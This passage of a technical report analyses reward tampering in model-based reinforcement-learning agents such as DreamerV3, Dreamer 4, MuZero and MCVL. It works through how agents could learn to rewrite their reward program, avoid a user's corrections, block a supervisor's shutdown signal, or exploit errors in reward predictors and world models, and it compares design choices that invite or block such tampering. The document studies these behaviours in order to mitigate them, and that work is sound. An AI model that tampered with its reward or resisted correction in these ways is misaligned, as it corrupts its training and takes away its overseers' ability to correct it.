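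But the two score different things. Suppose the latent state s_k at imagined step k records both the state of the world, S_k, and the parameters of the reward program, Θ_k. The ignoring planner scores this step as

R(S_k; θ_t),

where θ_t stands for the parameters in force when it plans. An accurate DreamerV3 reward head gives

r̂(s_k) ≈ E[ R(S_k; Θ_k) | s_k ].

The reward head stays fixed during the rollout, but it estimates the output of whatever reward program is running in the imagined state. DreamerV3 therefore approximates realised-reward optimisation, even though it uses only its current networks.

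In the rocks-and-diamonds grid with the faulty starting function, a DreamerV3 agent that had explored thoroughly and could see both parameters would therefore learn to set them to +1, as the standard planner does. If the parameter tiles were out of reach, the agent would learn to avoid the user, because the user's correction would lower the best predicted reward. An ignoring planner has no such reason to avoid the user.

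The actor has no incentive to rewrite old rewards in the replay buffer, because doing so would affect the agent only through later training, which its imagined rollouts don't include. If the agent rewrote them by accident, the next updates would still fit the altered rewards. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in feedback can persist through updates.

### How far a 16-step rollout can see

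Sixteen steps may seem too few for a plan that tampers first and collects the reward much later, but the critic extends the horizon. DreamerV3 computes the return at each imagined step as

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [ (1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1} ],

with R_T = v_T at the end of the rollout. Here r_t is the predicted reward, c_t the predicted continuation, v_t the critic's estimate, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the return relies on the rest of the rollout. The discount factor γ is 0.997, so a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth about 333. The first 16 steps account for only about 16 of this.

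In the rock switch example, a diamond that stays in the goal area forever is worth about 333, and a rock that stays there with the switch flipped is worth about 3,333. If reaching the switch takes a detour of 100 steps without reward, the tampering plan is still worth about 2,470. The critic learns this value in stages. Rollouts that start near the switch reach it directly and raise the critic's estimates for nearby states. Rollouts that end in those states then pass the higher estimates back to states further away.

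The short rollout does limit the agent's ability to discover tampering. Every rollout starts from a state the agent has actually visited, so imagination reaches at most 16 steps beyond the agent's experience. An agent that has never been near the switch is unlikely to imagine flipping it. However, DreamerV3 rewards some randomness in the actor's choices, which makes an accidental visit more likely. Both points are inferences from the training procedure.

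The continuation head creates a similar incentive to prevent an episode from ending. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that a supervisor will end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.997, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.997 × 0.99), or about 77. If the agent has learned that blocking the supervisor's signal keeps the episode going, its expected return from blocking the signal is about 333. It could therefore gain by blocking the signal, even if it never touches its reward program.

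### Dreamer 4 and fixed data

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors. The agent never interacted with the game while learning. Training has three phases:

1. One network learns to compress video frames, and another learns to predict the next compressed frame from past frames and actions.
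2. A policy head learns to imitate the players, and a reward head learns to predict success at 20 tasks. The researchers derived the rewards, each 0 or 1, from events logged in the recordings.
3. The policy head and a new value head train on imagined rollouts, while the world model and reward head stay fixed.

Over 1,000 one-hour test episodes, the trained agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

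This design breaks the loop that makes DreamerV3 vulnerable. The agent cannot add tampered rewards to the recordings, and in the third phase a fixed function scores every imagined state. This is much closer to current-reward-function optimisation, although the function is a learned predictor rather than the designer's own program. The finished agent also doesn't use reward to choose its actions, so changing the reward channel after training would not teach it anything. Hafner and colleagues present offline learning as a way to avoid unsafe interaction with a partly trained agent. The claim that it would also block tampering is this report's inference from the training phases.

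The protection depends on the recordings being free of cheating. If some players had used a cheat that triggered the logged event for a diamond, the reward head could have learned to predict reward for the cheat. Even without cheating in the recordings, the head might respond to the diamond icon in the inventory instead of the diamond, much as the cleaning robot might value the picture of a clean floor.

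Dreamer 4 also keeps its policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy, called the prior. The training loss includes the penalty

0.3 × KL[ π ‖ π_prior ],

where KL measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from the prior's. If the policy always takes an action to which the prior gives a probability of 0.001, the penalty in that state is 0.3 × ln(1000), or about 2.1. This discourages unusual behaviour without forbidding it. The starting point of the search may matter more, because the policy begins as a copy of the prior and samples its own imagined actions. A tampering plan that needs ten actions, each with a probability of 1 per cent, would initially turn up about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If players in the recordings often tampered, however, the prior would make tampering more likely.

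The policy update uses only whether a return was better or worse than expected, not by how much. A huge tampered reward would therefore not have the outsized effect on the actor that it could have in DreamerV3. It would still push the policy towards tampering, because the return would be better than expected.

### Errors in the imagined world

A fixed world model may mispredict the reward for tampering because its training data included no examples of it. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) used recordings of 200 tasks to train a smaller model based on Dreamer 4's design. Its errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the data. For example, it might reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one it had seen in training. A model like this might reconstruct a flipped switch as unflipped. The reward head would then predict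 an ordinary reward, accidentally hiding the benefit of tampering.

Errors in the world model can also cause it to predict rewards that don't exist. Hafner and colleagues report that items in Dreamer 4's imagined inventory sometimes change over time, so a policy might find a way to make an imagined item turn into a diamond. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, although a weaker form can be avoided within a limited planning horizon.

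Researchers can correct such world-model errors with new real-world data. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the imagined box jump into its grasp. The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and used the recordings to correct the world model. New recordings would not correct a tampering plan this way, because the plan yields its reward in the real world too.

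Some later systems routinely collect new data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's behaviour back into a world model that predicts both video frames and rewards. Hansen and Wang send an agent towards situations where they expect their model to fail. If the agent could reach the reward channel and the data contained few examples of it, this method might lead the agent there. Hafner and colleagues also suggest adding small amounts of corrective online data to Dreamer 4. Tampered rewards could then reach the reward head again, unless the designers kept the head fixed or checked the new rewards.

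*Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies in imagination and keeps the scoring separate. A small classifier takes the latent state and gives a reward of 1 if it classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The imagined rollout ends once the classifier is more than 90 per cent confident, so the policy can't keep collecting reward after finishing. This is close to query access as long as nobody retrains the classifier on received reward, but it too may leave an incentive to fool the camera.

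### The closest existing tests

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, argues that agents with world models are more capable of reward hacking because they can simulate the consequences of their actions. Parmar also added a patch to an image fed to a small debugging version of DreamerV3 and found a slight change in the agent's next action. This experiment doesn't test the claim about reward hacking, because the interference came from outside and the agent had no way to affect its own reward.

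The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* could tamper with their reward, but they used PPO, a common learning algorithm without a world model. A modest penalty for tampering made them do the task again. A DreamerV3 agent might respond similarly, since its reward head would learn both the penalty and the benefit of tampering, but a penalty smaller than the benefit would leave the incentive in place.

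*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a suitable environment, a tomato-watering world where the reward depends on what the agent observes and standing in one particular cell makes every tomato look watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returned to this collection of environments with language models as the agents. Judging by the algorithms, DreamerV3 would probably learn to stay in that cell once it had found it by exploring. An agent trained like Dreamer 4 on recordings of people watering tomatoes would be more likely to water them, provided that nobody in the recordings had stood in the cell.

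## Which parts of MuZero-style agents invite or block tampering?

MuZero, unlike Dreamer, searches through imagined futures before every move. Its world model learns only what helps predict reward, value and the agent's choices, and has no decoder to reconstruct what the agent sees. A MuZero agent that tampered by accident and got a high reward would probably learn to do it again. However, studies of trained agents suggest that its search would rarely find a tampering plan the agent had never tried. None of these studies gave an agent access to its own reward channel, so these conclusions about tampering are inferred from the algorithm and from how the agents play games.

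### How MuZero plans and learns

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program whose designers had supplied the rules of each board game, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games. It has three functions, all neural networks that train together:

| Function | Equation | What it does |
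|---|---|---|
| Representation | s⁰ = h(o_1, …, o_t) | Turns past observations into a latent state |
| Dynamics | r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k) | Predicts the reward and the next latent state after an imagined action |
| Prediction | p^k, v^k = f(s^k) | Gives each action a probability (the policy) and estimates the reward still to come (the value) |

The superscript k counts imagined steps. Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures from the present latent state. A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score

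Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to s) / (1 + visits to a).

Q is the average return of earlier simulations through the action, P is the probability the policy gives the action, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches a new state, MuZero predicts its reward and value and updates the averages along the path. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then favours the action with the most visits.

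Training replays stored steps. It feeds the model the actions that the agent really took and compares five steps of predictions with their targets:

L = Σ_k [ ℓ(u_{t+k}, r^k) + ℓ(z_{t+k}, v^k) + ℓ(π_{t+k}, p^k) ].

Each ℓ measures the distance between a target and a prediction, u is the received reward, and π is the share of visits that the search gave to each action. A small penalty on large network weights completes the loss. In Atari, the value target is

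z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}u_{t+n} + γ^n V_{t+n},

where V is the search's own estimate of what comes after the first n rewards.

Received reward therefore trains the reward prediction directly and the value prediction through z, and the policy learns to imitate a search that uses both. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the real rewards in z help MuZero when its networks are small, because they make up for errors in the predicted rewards. A tampered reward would also enter the value function through z, even if the predicted reward did not reflect it.

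AlphaZero's search gets the result of a finished game from a program that implements the rules, which is close to having query access. MuZero's search always uses the network's estimate. This lets MuZero work where nobody can write down the rules, but it also means that if tampering has distorted the estimates, the search has nothing fixed to check them against.

### What the model has to get right

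MuZero's latent state doesn't have to match the true state of the world or contain enough information to redraw the screen. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a formal basis and named MuZero as an example. The definition uses the Bellman update,

T_π V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ],

where the policy π chooses the action a, s′ is the next state, and V is any function that gives each state a number. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them.

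In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues weakened this requirement so that the model only has to give every policy in the set its true value. They argue that MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on the model's error by this standard.

Such a model can ignore much of the world. Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy depends only on x. The model can then get y completely wrong without harming planning. Grimm and colleagues give the background of an image as an example of y.

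In this theory, the reward is whatever the environment delivers, even after the agent has tampered with it. While the cleaning robot's reward program is intact, litter affects value, so the model has to track it. If the robot permanently edits the program to always return the maximum, litter no longer affects value. The model can then ignore litter, even though removing it is still the robot's task.

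MuZero's loss compares the predicted reward with the reward the channel delivered, even when that reward doesn't match the task. In the rock switch example, the loss therefore trains the model to predict 10, not −1, for a rock with the switch flipped.

A perfect model would make tampering more likely. Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model is value equivalent for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. So if tampering maximizes the reward the agent receives, an agent that plans perfectly in such a model will tamper.

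The guarantee can fail if the set omits even one policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one. The model may then undervalue it, leading the planner to choose a worse one. The set could easily omit a tampering policy that the agent has never tried, since MuZero learns only from what it has done.

Voelcker and colleagues proved that MuZero's value loss is biased in environments with random outcomes, even if the model is correct. MuZero might therefore misjudge the value of a tampering action that works only some of the time.

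### What researchers found in the latent states

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small MuZero agents on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car out of a valley. The latent states had only four or eight numbers, which made them easier to plot.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* traced the same successful run through the latent space in two ways. For one path, the representation function encoded every real observation. For the other, it encoded only the first observation, and the dynamics function predicted the later latent states from the actions. The two paths often ended up in different regions of the latent space. MuZero's loss has no term that keeps them together.

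This drift would be a problem for a designer who wants to score beliefs instead of observations. Suppose a program learns from encoded observations to recognise when the diamond is in the goal area. During planning, it would have to read predicted latent states, which may look quite different, and it could misread them. De Vries and colleagues brought the encoded and predicted states closer together by penalising the distance between them. The penalty sped up learning on the car task but didn't help on the pole task.

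The predicted states were still useful for planning. Agents that observed the true state only once every 10 steps kept solving the car task. One agent with the penalty solved it while observing the state only once every 200 steps, though these results come from single runs.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the latent states of larger models by training a decoder alongside MuZero on five games. The decoded boards for Go and Gomoku (a game of five in a row) were mostly accurate, but they became blurry by about 20 imagined steps. The decoded images for the three Atari games were worse. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the decoder often failed to show the ball even when the latent state came directly from a real observation. On-screen scores also tended to blur after imagined steps.

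Unfamiliar situations were harder to decode. Errors were larger for positions from early in training, which were no longer typical of the agent's play. The search trees for Gomoku contained illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded boards after these moves were blurry. An imagined tampering action that the agent has never taken might be just as poorly defined.

The ball's absence from the decoder's output doesn't prove that the latent state omits it, because the decoder may have failed to extract it. Training a decoder alongside MuZero also changes the latent state being studied, pushing it to keep more visual detail. Guei and colleagues found that the decoder had little overall effect on playing strength, so a designer could probably add one to help keep facts like the position of litter in the latent state, as Dreamer's decoder does.

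### Could the search find an untried tampering plan?

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts the results of unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers trained 30 agents on the pole task, 30 on a spacecraft-landing game, and 20 on Breakout. For a given series of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment gave.

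The model was accurate over a few steps of the agent's own behaviour, but its errors grew over longer series of actions. Jinke He and colleagues also tested every series of eight actions on the pole task and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a series, the worse the model predicted its reward. On the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

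They also tested whether search could make up for this. They removed the policy's guidance, so the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value estimates with random rollouts inside the model. On the pole task, this search had some success but did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. In the other two games it failed completely. Restoring the policy's guidance helped, partly because it kept the search near actions the model predicted well.

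The search formula shows how strong this guidance can be. MuZero rescales the values in each tree to run from 0 to 1, and an untried action starts with a Q of 0. Suppose the policy gives a tampering action a probability of 0.001. After 49 simulations, its score is about

0 + 1.25 × 0.001 × √49 ≈ 0.009.

If a familiar action has a rescaled value of 0.5, the search won't try the tampering action unless the policy gives it a probability of at least about 6 per cent. MuZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root of the tree, so the search sometimes tries an unlikely first action, but it adds no noise at the later steps of a long plan.

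For the agent to choose an untried tampering plan, the policy therefore has to propose it, the dynamics function has to predict its effect on the reward channel, and the model has to predict a high reward without any examples. The model could also wrongly predict a high reward for a plan whose effects it models poorly, and experience would correct that error only if the plan failed to tamper with the reward.

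These obstacles may be smaller in other environments. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it still matched a search with a perfect simulator. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations. A model that has learned simple, regular rules may predict the results of unfamiliar plans quite well, and a computer's reward program follows more regular rules than a video game does. Jinke He and colleagues studied small agents, so their results are weak evidence about much larger models.

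Tampering that the agent has already tried is much easier to repeat. After one accidental use of the rock switch, training raises the predicted reward and value of using it, the search visits that plan more often, and the policy learns to imitate the search. The model then gets more data on tampering, which makes its predictions about tampering more accurate.

Such an accident is most likely early in training. In Atari, MuZero at first chooses actions in proportion to their visits, so an action with 2 per cent of the visits has a 1 in 50 chance of being chosen. Later it raises the visit shares to the fourth power before choosing. If one other action has the remaining 98 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 in 6 million.

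A huge tampered reward also has less influence on the search than it could have on DreamerV3's actor. With values of −10 for the rock, 10 for the diamond and 100 for tampering, rescaling gives 0, 0.18 and 1. Raising the tampering reward to a million would leave its rescaled value at 1, but the diamond's would fall almost to 0, giving the search little reason to prefer the diamond to the rock.

### Reanalyse and old rewards

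MuZero's searches require a lot of computation, so a variant called Reanalyse learns more from old data. It returns to a stored observation, repeats the search with the latest networks, and uses the result as a new training target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as reusing the observations and actions while updating their training targets.

Reanalyse refreshes the policy and value targets but not the reward target. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, keep the recorded reward as the target for the reward prediction, and in Atari they include five recorded rewards in each value target. With a discount factor of 0.997, five tampered rewards of 10 add 49.7 to the value target, whatever the latest network would predict. Reanalyse's new search also relies on networks that learned from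 the same rewards, so it may favor tampering more strongly than the original search did.

Tampered rewards can also last longer with Reanalyse, which can draw on everything the agent has ever done. The original Atari agent keeps only its latest 125,000 sequences of 200 steps, so old rewards eventually drop out. Schrittwieser and colleagues also suggest choosing old episodes by their total reward, so that the agent learns quickly from rare successes. An episode with large tampered rewards would then be among the first chosen.

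Keeping old rewards could also interfere with legitimate corrections. If the user fixes a mistake in the reward program but nothing the agent observes shows the change, the old records keep biasing its predictions toward the faulty program's rewards. A designer with query access could instead replace the old rewards by applying the current reward program to the stored observations. This would incorporate corrections and remove the effects of reward-function tampering, though not of input tampering. MuZero's designers had no reason to do this, because they treat the recorded number as the "true" reward.

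A version of Reanalyse called MuZero Unplugged trains only on recorded experience, so, as with Dreamer 4, the agent can't add tampered rewards to its own training data. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the reward function can't learn the correct reward for an action that never appears in the recordings. A tampering action missing from them is therefore unlikely to get an accurate reward forecast.

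MuZero Unplugged may be less protected than Dreamer 4 if the recordings contain tampering, because it lacks Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the players' behaviour. It often improves greatly on its data, matching or beating the agent that produced the recordings in 44 of 46 Atari games and scoring more than 20 times as much in several. Its ability to build on rare successes would also help it build on a rare episode of tampering.

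*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaces the tree search with a single imagined step and outperforms MuZero Unplugged by 43 per cent on the Atari benchmark. An agent that looks only one step ahead has less opportunity to combine unfamiliar actions into a new tampering plan, but it could still learn from tampered rewards in its recorded training data.

### Predicting which action will win

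A recent system works without even an imagined next state. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write machine-learning programs, run them, and keep the one with the best score. A run can take hours, so some agents use a language model to predict how each program would perform. Lee and colleagues instead train a model, ForeCritic, to estimate directly which of two programs would score higher, without predicting the scores themselves.

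Their argument resembles the case for value equivalence. A prediction of what a run would produce uses only information the agent already has, so it can't support a better choice than the best possible direct judge with the same information. It can also lead to a worse choice, as in one of their examples, where a program's log contains one entry about success and ten about irrelevant details. The better program succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 30 per cent, but a simple model fitted to the whole log estimates 16 and 85 per cent, so it always picks the worse program.

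ForeCritic was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs whose real scores were recorded. It picked the better program in 79.4 per cent of 12,438 new pairs, while general-purpose language models were correct on 53 to 62 per cent. When both programs in a pair were new to it, ForeCritic was correct 71.5 per cent of the time. Adding it to three existing agents cut their average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Average scores stayed within 0.01 of the original in two agents and rose in the third, with one run per task.

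Lee and colleagues' design has much in common with MuZero's, though they don't study tampering. ForeCritic's training targets are recorded scores, so if some programs in its training data had won by overwriting the file that holds their score, it could have learned to prefer such programs. ForeCritic also produces no imagined outcome for a person to inspect or a separate reward program to score.

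The fixed training data offer some protection, because the agents can't teach ForeCritic anything during a search. Lee and colleagues hope that later versions will keep learning from the agents' runs, which would remove this protection. They recommend still running the chosen program as a check, which would expose an ordinary bad prediction but not a program that overwrites its own score.

### Dreamer and MuZero compared

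In both families, the designer makes several choices that affect tampering. The effects in this table are inferences from the algorithms. "Blocks" means a choice removes one route to tampering, not every route.

| Design choice | Option | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Predictor that learns from received reward (DreamerV3, MuZero) | Invites | It learns to forecast high reward for tampering |
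| | Predictor that learns from recordings and then stays fixed (Dreamer 4) | Blocks | The agent's own tampering can't change it |
| | The designer's reward program, applied to imagined states (standard in neither family) | Blocks | Tampered rewards don't affect the scores, though false pictures still can |
| What the latent state must encode | Everything in view (DreamerV3) | Neutral | It keeps facts about the task, but also any visible part of the channel |
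| | Only what predicts reward, value and policy (MuZero) | Invites | It can lose track of the task once tampering has cut the link to reward |
| How the agent chooses actions | Search with a learned policy as guide (MuZero) | Neutral | It could find a new tampering plan, but tends to stay near familiar behaviour |
| | Actor that trains on imagined rollouts (DreamerV3) | Neutral | It can learn to tamper in imagination, but every rollout starts from a state the agent has visited |
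| | Actor with a penalty for departing from human play (Dreamer 4) | Blocks, weakly | Unusual actions cost something, but a large enough advantage can outweigh the penalty |
| Data | New experience during training (DreamerV3, MuZero) | Invites | One accident can supply the first tampered rewards |
| | Fixed recordings (Dreamer 4, MuZero Unplugged) | Blocks | The agent can't add tampered rewards, provided that the recordings contain none |
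| Old rewards | Reused as recorded (DreamerV3, MuZero with or without Reanalyse) | Invites | Tampered rewards keep training the agent after the tampering ends |
| | Episodes with the highest reward first (an option for Reanalyse) | Invites | Successful tampering gets the most attention |
| | Recomputed with the present reward program (standard in neither family) | Blocks | It replaces tampered numbers and applies the user's corrections to old data |

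## Has scoring by present values worked in a trained agent?

Scoring by present values has worked in small simulated tasks, although not in the form the theory describes. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used an agent's present reward predictor and value function to choose which experiences it learns from. In seven tasks with a source of false reward, their agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But an agent with nothing to gain from tampering can still find plans that its reward predictor or world model rates too highly, and trained policies have done this in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

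### Screening experience instead of plans

An ordinary agent that flips the rock switch by accident stores the high rewards in its replay buffer and learns to flip the switch again. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) checks each new step before it enters the buffer:

1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward it predicted. If they nearly match, it stores the step without further checks.
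2. If they differ, it makes two copies of its networks. One copy trains for a fixed number of updates on the existing buffer, and the other trains for the same number with the new step included.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states in a model of the environment, and scores them with its present reward predictor and value function.
4. It stores the new step if the second policy scores at least as well as the first. Otherwise it discards the step and the environment resets.

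The score of a rollout is

G = R(s_0, a_0) + γR(s_1, a_1) + … + γ^{n−1}R(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n),

where R is the reward predictor and Q is the value function, which stands in for everything after step n. Both stay fixed during the comparison.

The rock switch is one of the seven tasks. Suppose the agent flips the switch, pushes a rock into the goal area and receives a reward of 10 where it predicted −1. The copy that trains without this step keeps bringing diamonds, while the copy that trains with it learns to flip the switch and bring rocks. As before, bringing the diamond scores 10 under the agent's present values and bringing the rock scores −10 (ignoring the discount), so the agent discards the step.

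Some details of the design come from failed attempts. Opryshko and colleagues at first trained only one copy and compared it with the current policy, but the copy sometimes scored higher because it had trained longer. They also tried starting the comparison from the current state, which was useless once a rock was in the goal area because neither policy could remove it. They now start from the beginning of the episode.

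In the theory, a planner scores a tampering plan with its present reward function and never carries it out. An MCVL agent explores as an ordinary agent would and may well flip the switch. The check comes afterward and determines only whether the agent learns from the result. The underlying algorithms, DDQN and TD3, also choose actions directly from what they have learned, without searching through imagined futures. So the experiments test present values as a filter on training data, but they don't show how well a planner would do if it used present values to choose its plans.

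The check resembles the considering planner more than the ignoring one, because it predicts how a change would affect later behaviour and judges that behaviour by present values. It probably shares the considering planner's main drawback. If a user corrects a faulty reward program, the corrected rewards will differ from the predicted ones, and a policy that learns from them may score worse by the old standard, in which case the agent would discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated predictor can entrench bad preferences, but none of their tasks involves a user correcting the rewards.

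### How much harm can pass the check

The method comes with a proof that the check works if the scores are accurate enough. Suppose a policy's score is always within ε of its true expected return, the return under the reward the designer intended. The difference between two policies' scores is then within 2ε of the difference between their true returns. If learning from a step would lower the true return by more than 2ε, the policy that learned from it must score lower, and the agent discards the step. For the same reason, the agent never discards a step that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

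The size of ε depends on the errors of the two networks. Let ε_R be the reward predictor's largest error for any state and action, and ε_Q the value function's largest error. A harmful step is sure to fail the check if it costs more than

2 [ (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γ^n × ε_Q ].

With γ = 0.9, n = 10, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_Q = 2, the limit is 2 × (0.65 + 0.70), or about 2.7. If the intended reward is between 0 and 1 per step, the best possible return is 10, so a step that loses a quarter of that could still pass. Longer rollouts lower the limit because they rely less on the value function. It is 3.8 for one-step rollouts and about 2.1 for 30-step rollouts.

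The guarantee has three weaknesses. It uses the largest errors over all states, including states the agent has never visited, where a neural network could be wrong by any amount. It also assumes that the rollouts use the environment's true dynamics. Finally, the limit applies to each step separately, so a series of accepted steps could each do some harm. However, Opryshko and colleagues expect most of the networks' errors to cancel in the comparison, because the same networks score both policies.

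### Seven tasks

Four of the tasks are gridworlds and three are simulated robots.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Source of false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell pays 5 each time the agent steps on it, but using it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The penalty for crossing depends on whether a supervisor is present |
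| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds to the goal area | The rock switch |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward on four legs | Hard impacts at speed corrupt a sensor and add a large bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Running fast with a low front end confuses a speed sensor and adds a bonus |

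The agents first needed some experience without false reward. In the gridworlds, they trained in a copy of the environment that offered no opportunity to cheat. For the robots, a period of random movement was enough, since it rarely triggers the bonus.

Opryshko and colleagues ran every task with ten random seeds and compared MCVL with the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, which MCVL never received. The two reached comparable final performance in all seven tasks, while the unprotected algorithms learned to exploit the false reward. In HalfCheetah, the MCVL agent's average was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, perhaps because it sometimes discarded legitimate steps.

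In a version of Box Moving where the bonus cell doesn't interfere with the task, the agent accepted every step and learned the best policy, so the agents weren't simply avoiding surprising rewards. Discarding every step with a surprising reward kept the agent from reaching the best performance because it also threw away useful information. Replacing suspicious rewards with a large punishment also worked less well. As punished steps accumulated in the buffer, the copies no longer learned to cheat during the forecast, so the check had less to detect.

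### What the method depends on

Without clean pretraining data, MCVL did no better than the algorithm it was meant to protect. Preserving the agent's present values helps only if they already favour the task. In Box Moving, 300 pretraining steps were enough for every seed, although most agents had not yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

In Tomato Watering, the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition, because the bucket causes a reward predictor that scores imagined pictures to give the wrong reward. Belief-based rewards also require such a model. The scoring rollouts in the other tasks used the true dynamics too, except in one extra test in Box Moving, where a learned model worked just as well.

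The check takes a lot of computation. In most of the gridworlds, each copy trained for at least 5,000 updates every time the agent tested a step. For the robots, the agents tested only steps that produced large surprises, and training still took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Training on HalfCheetah took 272 minutes instead of 65. Comparing the policy before and after a single update would take much less computation, but it didn't reliably prevent cheating, because one update hardly changes what the agent does.

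Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did nearly as well as MCVL. They froze the reward predictor after pretraining and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the received rewards, without any check. This is closer to current-reward-function optimisation than MCVL is, since a fixed function scores everything the agent does. The method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the frozen predictor was inaccurate and nine of ten seeds ended below the worst seed trained on the true reward. It also failed in Tomato Watering, though the comparison there isn't fair, because only MCVL could use the undeceived model.

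One of the ten Ant seeds failed in a different way. Its policy found an error in the frozen predictor, which forecast far more reward for the policy's behaviour than any policy could actually earn. The agent's real performance collapsed. It gained nothing from the corrupted sensor, because the predictor had stopped learning from received reward.

### Searching for the reward predictor's mistakes

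An agent can exploit its reward predictor even if the reward channel is intact and every reward it delivers is correct. Suppose people judge the cleaning robot's work perfectly but slowly, so the designer trains a predictor on a sample of their judgements. The predictor may be accurate for ordinary rooms, but there are far more strange states than ordinary ones, and the planner has to find only one that the predictor overrates. Similarly, when researchers search for the image that a classifier scores highest as a dog, the result can be a strange pattern that no person would call a photograph of a dog.

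Searching over more plans makes this worse. Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will appear to be worth about 0.15, and the best-looking of a million about 0.49. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, but choosing from more plans tends to select a larger error.

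The usual remedy is to keep updating the predictor. When the agent does something new, people judge the result and the predictor learns from their judgement. This works if the agent tries a bad plan on a small scale first. But a capable planner can develop a plan entirely in imagination and carry it out in full on the first attempt. If the result is disastrous and irreversible, the correction comes too late. A considering planner might also foresee the correction and try to prevent it.

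Everitt and Hutter argue that plans based on a world model's errors usually fail, which seems right for errors about what will happen. An error about how good a state is can be more dangerous, because the plan may reach the state the planner predicted, and that state may be terrible.

### Policies that exploit their world models

Most recent experiments concern errors in predicting what will happen. A world model learns to be accurate on average over its training data, and *Deep SPI* (2025) gives an example of how this can mislead a planner. If the policy that collected the data almost never took a certain action, the model can be badly wrong about that action and still have a low average error. A new policy planned inside the model may then choose that action all the time and perform worse than the old one.

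*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The weaker form of exploitation, which a short enough planning horizon can avoid, counts only reversals in which each side prefers its policy by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the probabilities that the model gives to the results of any single action. For rewards between 0 and 1, such reversals are impossible as long as

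1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

The left side measures how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the right side is 11, so the guarantee covers discount factors up to about 0.91. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333, which requires δ below about 0.00001. A learned model of a complicated environment is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere. But the formula describes the worst case, so a model that fails this test may still be safe to plan with.

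This problem has appeared in robot experiments. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, trained robot policies inside a model that generates video of what the robot's camera would see. A separate classifier labelled the generated images as showing success or failure at the task. During training, success in the generated videos could keep rising while success in the real test environment lagged. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a policy that learned to move its gripper in front of a cube because its first world model did not capture the fine spatial details of that movement.

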